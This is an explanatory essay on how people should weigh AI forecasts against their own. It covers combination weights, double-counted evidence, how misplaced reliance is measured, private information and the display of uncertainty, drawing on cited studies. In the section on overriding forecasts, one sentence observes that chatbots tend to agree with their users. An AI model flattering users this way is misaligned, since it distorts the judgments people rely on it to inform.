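The rest, $1-w^*$, is the weight of advice the AI deserves. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, derives the same formula and adds that combining the two estimates with the best weights never gives a larger error variance than the better estimate alone.

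Suppose the owner's estimates are typically off by $100,000 and the AI's by about $110,000. In units of $100,000, the error variances are 1.0 and 1.2. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, she should give her own estimate a weight of 0.59 and the AI's 0.41, which makes the combined forecast about $441,000. Its error variance is about 0.81, lower than either estimate's. The AI deserves about two-fifths of the weight even though it is less accurate than she is, because some of its errors cancel some of hers.

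The benefit shrinks as the correlation rises:

| Correlation of errors | Owner's weight | AI's weight | Combined error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| about 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.34 | −0.34 | 0.99 |

The AI's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals her typical error divided by the AI's typical error, which is about 0.91 here. Above that, the formula gives the AI a negative weight, which means moving her forecast away from the AI's. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that negative weights appear when forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate. But weights calculated from past data are very unstable then. Most forecasters replace negative weights with zero, which is sensible for anyone without a long record of past forecasts.

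The same cutoff applies to people's own estimates. If the owner's typical error were twice the AI's and the correlation were 0.5, her estimate would deserve no weight.

Irreducible uncertainty does not change the weights. If a new road or a recession that neither she nor the AI could have foreseen adds 10 to both error variances, it also adds 10 to the term $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, because both forecasts miss the same surprise. These additions cancel out in the formula, so the weights stay at 0.59 and 0.41, even though the variances rise to 11.0 and 11.2 and the correlation to 0.95. Noise that affects every forecaster equally is therefore no reason to give an AI less weight, though people tend to abandon algorithms as outcomes become noisier.

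### Why a rough weight is usually good enough

Hardly anyone knows these variances, but the weights don't have to be exact. In the original restaurant example, giving the AI any weight between 0 and 0.82 is better than ignoring it. People commonly give advice a weight of 0.2 to 0.3, and a weight of 0.25 would give the owner about 85% of the possible reduction in error variance. If the variances were swapped, so that the AI was more accurate than the owner, the same weight would give her only two-thirds of the possible reduction.

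A plain average of the two estimates has an error variance of 0.82, almost as low as the best possible 0.81. Simple averages often beat weights calculated from past errors. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) discusses Smith and Wallis's explanation that calculating the weights adds noise. In the restaurant example, a standard approximation is that this noise increases the error variance by 0.81 divided by the number of past cases. The owner would therefore need about 90 cases before calculated weights could be expected to beat a plain average, and few people have made 90 comparable forecasts.

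A plain average is a poor choice when one estimate is much more accurate than the other. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average does worse than the better estimate alone when the other's typical error is more than about 1.3 times as large.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI that relies on the same sources as the user deserves little weight, however accurate it is. Suppose the owner averages four independent market reports, each with an error variance of 12, so her average has a variance of 3. The AI averages two such reports, for a variance of 6. If she hasn't seen those two reports, she should give the AI a weight of one-third, which lowers her variance to 2. If they are among her four, the AI deserves no weight. Giving it one-third anyway would count those two reports twice and raise her variance to about 3.3.

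Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this problem in general terms in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has, so it is 0 if both of the AI's reports are new to the owner and 1 if she has read both. In their model, the change in a person's performance equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for combining it badly. When people treat overlapping evidence as independent, the penalty can exceed the value, so an AI can make their decisions worse even though it has information they lack.

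In this model, if a more capable AI gathers more information at random from the same pool, its overlap with what people know stays about the same. If the AI gained access to a new source, such as the restaurant's booking system, its overlap with what the owner knows could be larger or smaller.

Overlap matters even more for probabilities, because averaging them can give a badly wrong answer. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI used independent evidence, flags from both raise it to 83%, but averaging their forecasts still gives 6.5%. If the AI instead read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, its flag adds no information, and 6.5% is correct.

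Experts don't seem to be good at deciding how much weight to give an AI. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the overlap between the two. These mistakes can partly offset each other, because giving the AI little weight limits the harm from counting shared evidence twice. But when the AI's information is new, giving it too little weight wastes it.

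People underweight information from other humans too. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people responded much less to information someone else had discovered than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves. This happened even when they saw the other person's information directly, so poor communication can't be the whole explanation.

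### An AI that trailed the market but improved its forecasts

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster shows how a less accurate forecaster can still be useful. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues reported a backtest on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology. The system forecast each market on five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. The weighted average of the two forecasts with the lowest Brier score gave the AI a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67, and it scored 0.106 on questions that weren't used to choose the weights. With those weights, a market forecast of 40% and an AI forecast of 70% would combine to about 50%.

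The Brier score is an average squared error, so the formula for two estimates applies here. The reported scores and weights imply that the AI's errors and the market's errors had a correlation of about 0.8. The AI would have deserved some weight at any correlation below about 0.94.

The AI's weight is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.47, and the five questions about each market share one outcome. This was also a backtest, so leakage may have made the AI look more useful than it was. In a live test on 64 markets, the AI scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample was too small to show which was better.

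Combining forecasts doesn't always help. On an easier set of 76 market questions, the AI scored 0.075 alone and a slightly worse 0.079 when combined with the market price. The calculation gave the AI most of the weight, but the interval for that weight ran from 0.42 to 1.00. With so few questions, noise in the weights may have hurt the combined forecast more than the market's information helped it.

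### When a better forecast changes nothing

A forecast affects a decision only if it moves the probability across the point at which a person would act. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain this with a precaution against bad weather. If the precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, it is worth taking when the expected loss is greater than the cost:

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

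If a precaution costs $10 and would prevent a $100 loss, a person should take it whenever the probability of the loss is above 10%. Someone who thinks the probability is 30% should already take it, so an AI forecast of 60% shouldn't change their decision. But if they think the probability is 8% and the AI persuades them that it is 12%, they should now take the precaution.

A wrong decision does little harm when the true probability is close to the threshold. At 12%, the expected loss without the precaution is 12 and the precaution costs 10, so failing to act is worse by 2 on average. At 60%, it is worse by 50. The weight given to the AI's forecast therefore matters most when the user's and the AI's estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold and at least one is far from it.

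If both estimates fall on the same side of the decision threshold, no weighted average of them can change the decision, but combining independent evidence can. In the disease example, if a doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of disease, one flag doesn't justify treatment, but two independent flags do.

The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents only half of the loss, it is worth taking only when the probability of the loss is above 20%. People's own thresholds also vary between scenarios, as ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, found when it collected them. It proposed a "User Brier Score" that accounts for the thresholds people actually use.

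### Measuring the cost of misplaced reliance

Researchers often judge whether people give AI advice the right weight by counting how often people follow it. This count can hide large differences in how well people decide. Suppose an analyst predicts whether companies will meet their sales targets, and she and an AI disagree about 100 companies, so one of them is right about each. The AI is right about 40 of the 50 large companies, which publish a lot of data, but only 15 of the 50 small ones, which she knows personally.

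| How the analyst chooses | Times she follows the AI | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own prediction | 0 | 45 |
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 55 |
| Follows it on all the large companies only | 50 | 75 |
| Follows it on half of each group at random | 50 | 50 (on average) |
| Follows it on 20 random large companies only | 20 | 57 (on average) |

Guo and colleagues propose comparing a person's results with two reference points. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, which gives 55 correct predictions here. The benchmark is the result of making the best possible choice in each case with the information available, which gives 75. By working together, the analyst and the AI can therefore get at most 20 more correct predictions than the baseline.

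They then ask how well a perfect chooser would do who had to follow the AI as often as the person did. Any gap between that result and the benchmark comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest of the person's shortfall comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

An analyst who follows the AI on 50 companies chosen at random relies on it as often as she should. She still gets 25 fewer predictions right than the benchmark, entirely because she follows it on the wrong companies. If she follows it on only 20 large companies, she chooses well but follows it too rarely, so she gets 18 fewer right than the benchmark. More confidence in the AI would help her then, but it wouldn't help when she chooses at random, because what she needs is to learn where the AI does well.

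Random choices and the best possible ones both follow the AI 50 times, so counting agreement can't tell them apart. In their April 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis excluded research that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy. They point out that agreement doesn't show whether the AI changed someone's mind or the person already had the same answer. The studies they included still defined appropriate reliance in different ways.

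Even an analyst who made the best possible choices would accept wrong advice about 10 large companies and reject correct advice about 15 small ones. The cruder test that checks each piece of advice separately would count these as 25 mistakes.

Measuring losses also shows when the degree of reliance hardly matters. If a person and an AI are equally poor at a task, following the AI 20% or 80% of the time gives about the same results. Counting how often the person agrees with the AI could make that difference look like a serious problem.

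Benk and Sokol object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that this measure works only when the goals and options are already settled. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the fog as a storm approaches. An AI correctly says the left path is shorter, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The advice was accurate, but the hiker also needed to consider shelter, and perhaps waiting or turning back.

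This limit on what the measure can show applies to much everyday advice. A restaurant owner who asks whether a second branch will survive may never consider a food truck or a short lease. But the objection doesn't count against using the measure for repeated decisions with clear goals, such as how much stock to order.

### Giving every case the same weight

The best weight varies because people sometimes have information that an algorithm lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested whether people adjust for this. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's much the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. They followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something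 important and not closely enough when they didn't. This habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A shop manager might always average her own sales forecasts with an algorithm's, which predicts 100 sales for each of two products. She has no special information about the first product and guesses 140, so her combined forecast is 120, when she should have stayed at 100. She knows that a competitor has stopped selling the second product, which should add 60 sales, so she predicts 160. Averaging lowers that to 130 and removes half of the adjustment she had good reason to make. Her average weight might look reasonable, but both forecasts are worse than they need to be.

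In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it used that information. In a third, Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced error by 34% by encouraging people to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information. The shop manager would start from 100 for both products, adding nothing for the first and 60 for the second.

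*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* explains why it can be better to ask people how much to adjust an algorithm's forecast for information it lacks than to ask them for a complete forecast. To make a complete forecast, people must also process the information the algorithm already has, and they do this inconsistently, which adds random error. Asking only for the adjustment avoids that error. The advantage is smaller if people are also inconsistent in judging the information only they have, and it disappears if they are perfectly consistent with both kinds of information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

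### When private information justifies overriding an AI

Private information justifies a large adjustment if it strongly affects the outcome and the AI hasn't already taken it into account. Suppose an AI gives a founder's product launch a 70% chance of success, and she then learns that her main supplier is about to fail. If 5% of successful launches and 30% of failed ones have this problem, the news is six times as likely before a failure as before a success. She can update the forecast by multiplying the odds:

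$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.39$$

Odds of 0.39 to 1 are a probability of about 28%. If she would launch only with at least an even chance of success, she should now wait. Her 28% already includes everything behind the AI's forecast, so she should not average it with the AI's 70% to get 49%.

If the AI had already found reports of the supplier's problems, its 70% forecast might already account for them, in which case lowering it to 28% would count the bad news twice. She can check its sources, or tell it about the supplier and ask for a new forecast. She should describe the problem neutrally, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Unlike a chatbot, a fixed sales algorithm may have no place to enter the new fact.

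A person without private information can also have good reason to reject a forecast. The AI may have relied on a false claim or an outdated article, or answered a slightly different question. A forecast that the company will survive, for example, is weak evidence that this product will succeed. Correcting such an error and running the forecast again is usually better than replacing the forecast with a guess.

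One earlier miss is a much weaker reason to override the forecast, and so is a strong feeling that the AI is wrong. An experienced manager may sense real problems that she can't put into words, but overconfidence can feel the same to her. A record of her past overrides would help to tell the two apart. Research offers limited guidance on experts, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis tested novices.

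### Who should be responsible for the decision

Some people want a human to make the final decision even when an AI forecasts better. At the conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said predictive tools should take her up to the point of decision, but she wants "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility before deployment decisions are made". She compared this with keeping a person responsible for autonomous weapons.

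A forecast can't settle everything that matters in a decision. An AI may correctly give a flood a 15% chance, but an official still has to decide whether that risk justifies the disruption of an evacuation, and people who lose their homes or businesses need someone they can hold accountable for that choice. The official may also know something the forecast didn't account for, such as a closed bridge on the evacuation route.

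However, human judgment can also make decisions worse. Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, each case should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. In the model by Amin and colleagues, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Kayyem herself judges disaster management by how much harm it avoids, and even a responsible official may cause deaths by replacing a good forecast with a worse one.

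Separating responsibility for the decision from control over the probability can reduce this conflict. An official could decide in advance to evacuate whenever the forecast chance of a flood is above 10%, and remain answerable for that threshold and for the choice of forecaster. When a warning came, the official would check whether the forecast had missed facts such as the closed bridge, but would not lower the probability on a hunch. Checking still takes time, and the official may end up approving forecasts that nobody in the office can properly assess. Someone who believes that a person must make each decision could reasonably accept some loss of accuracy, but should find out how large the loss is.

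## How the presentation of a forecast changes trust

An AI can present the same forecast as "probably", "70%", a range or a chart, with or without reasons, warnings or a track record. A good format helps people rely more on good forecasts than on bad ones. A format that raises or lowers trust in all forecasts alike helps some people and harms others, depending on whether they already trusted the AI too little or too much.

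Suppose an AI makes 100 predictions, of which 70 are right, and a user follows 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, or 56 right and 24 wrong. A general warning that AI makes mistakes might lead the user to follow only 50% of each, or 35 right and 15 wrong. A better display might lead the user to follow only 40% of the wrong predictions but still 80% of the right ones, or 56 right and 12 wrong. Both changes reduce the number of wrong predictions the user follows, but only the better display helps the user tell right predictions from wrong ones.

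In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated their trust in each of fifteen AI predictions and also estimated its accuracy. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.87, so a trust rating mostly measures how accurate people think the AI is. They may be wrong about that, so asking people how much they trust a forecast doesn't show whether their trust is justified.

### Words and numbers

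In 1951 US intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior official responsible for the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

Organizations can try to standardize such words by defining them numerically. The UN's climate panel uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his co-authors tested this scale in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the numerical range was printed beside each phrase, people's interpretations were closer to the official meaning. An AI advisor could do the same by writing "likely (about 70%)".

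People also distort numbers, and prospect theory has a formula for this probability weighting:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $w(p)$ is the weight a person gives it in a decision. With $\gamma = 0.71$, an earlier estimate for Americans, people act as if a stated 10% were about 17% and a stated 90% were about 79%.

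Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether a display could correct for this. In one experiment, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration reduced the average error in the model's probabilities from about 9 percentage points to less than 1. This alone did not make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely, but they did when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated probabilities to offset the expected distortion, for example by showing roughly 90% instead of 80%. A second experiment, about loans, had the same result. People's ratings of their trust in the model did not differ noticeably between the versions.

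The method's drawback is that the displayed numbers are no longer the true probabilities. Someone who calculates that a precaution is worth taking above 85% would take it when the real chance is only 80%. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely decisions followed the forecasts, not whether the decisions were good. A person could become slightly more willing to cancel with every increase in the chance of rain and still cancel far too rarely.

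### The gap between an AI's confidence and its user's

A chatbot usually gives an answer and a fluent explanation, without a probability or a carefully chosen phrase to show how likely the answer is to be right. The user has to guess, although the model often has useful information about this that the user never sees. Language models choose words by assigning probabilities to the alternatives, so researchers can measure the probability a model gave to its answer, which is called the model's confidence.

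*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first round of experiments, 122 people each read the AI's ordinary explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

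The researchers used two measures. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and the share of answers that were right, so a gap of 0.26 means confidence was off by an average of 26 percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

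| AI | Measure | Model's confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration gap | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration gap | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration gap | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | Discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

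With ordinary explanations, users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. Users were also far too confident on the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4o, they were almost as well calibrated as the model, but they were just as bad at telling right answers from wrong ones as with the other two models, which a test of average trust would not have shown.

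A second round, with 179 people, varied the length and wording of the explanations. Each answer came with a statement that the AI was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

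The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when the AI wrote that it was not sure and highest when it wrote that it was sure. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the responses where it did. The table's last column shows the results. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" meant a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" meant 65% to 75%, and "sure" meant above 75%.

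The researchers chose those cut-offs because they worked best on the same data used to measure the improvement, which makes it look somewhat larger than it would be in practice. But when the results were averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's users still had a smaller calibration gap (0.203) and better discrimination (0.649) than with ordinary explanations. So matched wording probably helps people judge an AI's answers.

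Matched wording let people recognize a doubtful answer, but it didn't help them answer the questions, because they knew too little about the subject to find a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave their own answers after seeing the AI's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a similar result from 2020, in which confidence scores made people more selective but did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

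Someone with a doubtful forecast may have better options than someone with a doubtful exam answer. A restaurant owner who learns that an AI's forecast for her second branch is uncertain can ask for a shorter lease or wait for more sales figures, even if she can't make a better forecast herself.

The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may express their doubts more accurately. But the effect of length depends on how readers respond, so it could easily persist with newer models. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers may have strengthened it by training models on people's preferences, since people tend to prefer long, detailed answers.

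### When a hedge helps

In an experiment with medical questions that Kim and colleagues published in 2024, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in the chatbot and less likely to agree with it. Kim and colleagues also reported that participants' accuracy rose, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers, although Poelitz and colleagues describe the result as a general drop in reliance with no gain in accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects.

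Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of putting the hedges in the right or wrong places. In their task, a person tells an AI which puzzle piece to place but can't see the AI's board. The AI might have two pieces that fit the description "pink spiral" and choose the wrong one. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether the AI had placed the right piece.

With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't tell them from the right ones. When the messages instead described each piece precisely and included a hedge whenever the placement was wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

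That version depended on the researchers knowing which placements were wrong. When they instead based the hedges on the AI's own uncertainty, people deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The AI's uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying its errors. A chatbot that ends every forecast with "I could be wrong" gives users even less information about which forecasts to trust, because the warning is the same for good and bad ones.

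An AI's stated confidence can be a poor guide even when it is given as a number. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced trivia players in tournaments with 16 AI systems as possible teammates. The players gave an answer, saw the answers and stated confidence of two AI teammates, and then made a final choice. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The two percentages came from different systems, so there was no reason to expect them to be comparable. When people and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence worked hardly better than chance.

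### Ranges, dots and frequencies

A forecast of a quantity, such as an arrival time, involves many possible outcomes, so no single probability describes it fully. A range shows only two points from the spread of outcomes, but a density plot shows the whole spread as a smooth curve that is highest over the most likely values. A quantile dotplot shows the spread as a fixed number of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. If a bus forecast has 50 dots, each represents a 2% chance. Someone who plans to reach the stop at 8:10 can count the dots before 8:10, and if there are three, the chance of missing the bus is 6%.

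Counting the dots in a quantile dotplot turns a probability into a frequency, such as "3 out of 50", which many people find easier to understand. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites an experiment in which people estimated probabilities more accurately from quantile dotplots than from density plots.

People can read a chart accurately and still make a bad decision, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people according to how well they decided when to catch a bus. Each person used one of twelve displays, including ranges in words, several kinds of chart and a single arrival time with no uncertainty. With 50-dot plots, people earned 97% of what the best possible decisions would have earned, 5 percentage points more than with the single time, and their decisions were more consistent.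 A cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the bus will have come by each minute, did nearly as well.

Both displays outperformed ranges given in words, and the results for words depended on which range the researchers chose. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), which reanalyses the experiment, points out that a range in words leaves out information that even a perfectly rational reader would need. For example, two buses might both have an 80% chance of coming between 8:07 and 8:15, but the first has a 2% chance of coming earlier and the second has an 18% chance. A range in words would describe both buses identically, even though someone who gets to the stop at 8:07 is much more likely to miss the second.

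Weather researchers have found similar benefits from showing uncertainty. In three experiments published in 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. People who saw the probability of freezing as well as the expected temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act on them. Showing the probability reduced this reluctance, perhaps because people who know the chance of an error are less surprised by one.

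A range can mislead if readers don't know what it covers. Suppose an AI reports that second restaurants in a city take in $430,000 to $470,000 a year, with 95% confidence. If this is a confidence interval for the average, a single restaurant could easily take in $300,000 or $600,000. An owner needs a prediction interval, which would cover 95% of individual restaurants. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* cites evidence that confidence intervals are more misleading than prediction intervals. Animated charts that show one possible outcome after another helped reduce people's errors.

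The best width for a forecast range depends on the decision. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) tested forecast displays in three experiments and used 50% ranges because earlier research had found that they led to the best decisions in its task. But half of all outcomes should fall outside a 50% range, and readers may count each of these as an error.

Showing uncertainty has had smaller effects when the predictions come from an AI. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 people to make predictions such as whether a student would pass a course. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw how uncertain it was. Seeing the prediction greatly improved accuracy. Also seeing the uncertainty added a further improvement about a quarter as large, which was barely statistically significant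 ($p = 0.049$).

Even this small gain may be larger than a real system would produce, because Marusich and colleagues used the true outcomes to ensure that the uncertainty they showed was high quality. Nobody can do that with a real forecast, since the outcomes aren't yet known. In a second experiment, with 600 people, it made no significant difference whether the uncertainty was shown as a needle on a dial or as dots, or as a single probability or a spread.

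This doesn't contradict the bus experiment. Bus passengers had to choose a time, so the shape of the whole distribution mattered to them, whereas Marusich's participants only had to choose between two answers, so one probability was enough.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

People expect too little of an AI in some settings and too much in others. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants guessed that an AI had got about 5.8 of 10 tasks right, although its accuracy was 80%. They guessed that they had got about 6.5 right themselves with its advice.

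*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stating an AI's accuracy corrects such expectations. Participants read transcripts of an old television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

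The worst AI made people less accurate than they had been alone when they didn't know its accuracy. Telling them its accuracy prevented this, because they relied on it less. They relied on the best AI about as much whether or not they knew its accuracy, and it improved their results either way. Disclosure therefore made people more selective, whereas a general warning might have made them rely less on the good AI too. However, the stated figures were exactly right for the transcripts people saw, and a company's past record is a less certain guide to its next forecasts.

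*The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Analysis*) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more. Telling people how accurate each source was increased their use of advice from every source, and they used the more accurate sources more. People usually give advice too little weight, so using it more would often improve their estimates, but it could also lead them to rely too much on a poor advisor.

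People may underuse an AI's advice even when they know how accurate it has been. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. Most would have done far better by copying its answers.

In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) asked students to say whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The students could ask for help from an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time. The students themselves were right about 95% of the time on easy trials but did little better than guessing on hard ones. In the second experiment, they asked for help on 30% to 40% of hard trials and only 8% of easy ones. They understood when the algorithm was useful, but they should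 have asked for its help on every hard trial.

Students who had seen the algorithm make many early mistakes didn't later avoid it. Liang and colleagues think the stated accuracy had prepared them for errors. That is plausible, but every student knew the figure, so the study couldn't compare them with students who didn't.

### Adding a comparison

Telling people their own accuracy as well as the AI's could help them decide when to defer to the AI. In their third experiment, Liang and colleagues regularly showed students their own scores beside the algorithm's. The students asked for help on about half of the hard trials, but all of them saw the comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment what difference the comparison made.

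In a study by Altintas and colleagues, participants ran a bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day, with suggestions from an AI. One group continuously saw the AI's total profit beside their own. They rated their trust in the AI at 4.84 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.09 in a group that received suggestions and only general information. But the first group followed the suggestions only slightly more often, 48% of the time compared with 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in trust is also less certain because the researchers recruited most of the first group four months after the others.

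Showing people the error of the best achievable forecast might also persuade them to stop comparing the AI with perfection. No experiment testing this seems to have been published, but the bread shop shows why it could matter. In one version, demand was equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 950 loaves, so the best possible forecast would have missed by 225 loaves on average. In the other, demand ranged from 450 to 550, and the best possible forecast would have missed by 25. Participants didn't know either figure, so someone who saw a forecast miss by 200 loaves in the first version might have blamed the AI for an unavoidable error.

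Researchers could test whether comparisons change trust in an AI's forecasts by showing one group the AI's average error, a second group that error and their own, and a third group the AI's error and the best achievable error. The comparisons might have only a small effect. Many people in earlier experiments rejected an algorithm that they knew was better on average because they wanted a chance of being exactly right. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the best achievable error, so a company would have to use a substitute, such as the error of the market price or of the best human forecasters on the same questions.

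### When explanations help people find mistakes

Explanations often change trust without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. The explanation increased their confidence but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%.

In the bread shop experiment, showing people how the AI calculated its suggestions, and why it did so, made them less likely to follow those suggestions. They followed them 36% of the time, compared with 45% for people who saw neither explanation, although they didn't rate their trust in the AI any lower. Altintas and colleagues think that people who understood the method believed they could do the calculation better themselves. They were usually wrong, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI.

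Explanations are more useful when they include something people can check. For example, a precise description of the puzzle piece lets a person who asked for a pink spiral see that a blue one is wrong. In the trivia tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Players could use their own knowledge to compare the clue with the answer.

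Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were signs of a correct answer, but even these experts were more influenced by quotations and superficial similarity to the question. Agreement also misled teams, which failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time when one AI repeated their wrong answer.

Users can't check whether a new restaurant will succeed, but if an AI's forecast lists its sources, they can check whether a cited report gives the failure rate that the AI used. FutureSearch's forecast about colds came with 212 sources, far more than most people would open. If a long list affects readers the way a long explanation does, it could make them more confident even when they check none of the sources, though the experiments on length didn't include lists of sources. An AI would probably help users more by identifying the two or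 three facts that would change its forecast most if they were false, and linking to the evidence for each.

### One forecast in four formats

Suppose the restaurant owner needs her second branch to take in at least $350,000 in its first year to cover its costs. She asks an AI whether it will reach her target of $400,000. The AI could present the same forecast in any of these ways:

| Format | What the owner sees |
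|---|---|
| Words | "The branch will probably take in at least $400,000." |
| Percentage | "There is a 70% chance that the branch will take in at least $400,000." |
| Range | "There is an 80% chance that the branch will take in between $330,000 and $570,000." |
| Dots | A chart of 50 dots along a scale of dollars, with 35 at or above $400,000 and 15 below |

If a forecast is given only in words, a reader might take "probably" to mean anything from slightly better than even to almost certain. Several paragraphs of reasons would probably make the reader more confident in the forecast, whether or not it was sound.

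The percentage removes the ambiguity, and she can compare it with the lowest chance of success she would accept. But if the branch takes in $390,000 and misses her target, she may well call the forecast wrong, as about half of the people who read a 70% forecast did when the football team lost. The percentage also covers only the chance of reaching her target, but her decision depends more on whether the branch will cover its costs.

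The range shows that the result could be far from $400,000 in either direction and that $350,000 is near the low end, but she can't use it to work out the exact chance of falling short. She may treat all results inside the range as equally likely, and a result of $575,000 as a mistake.

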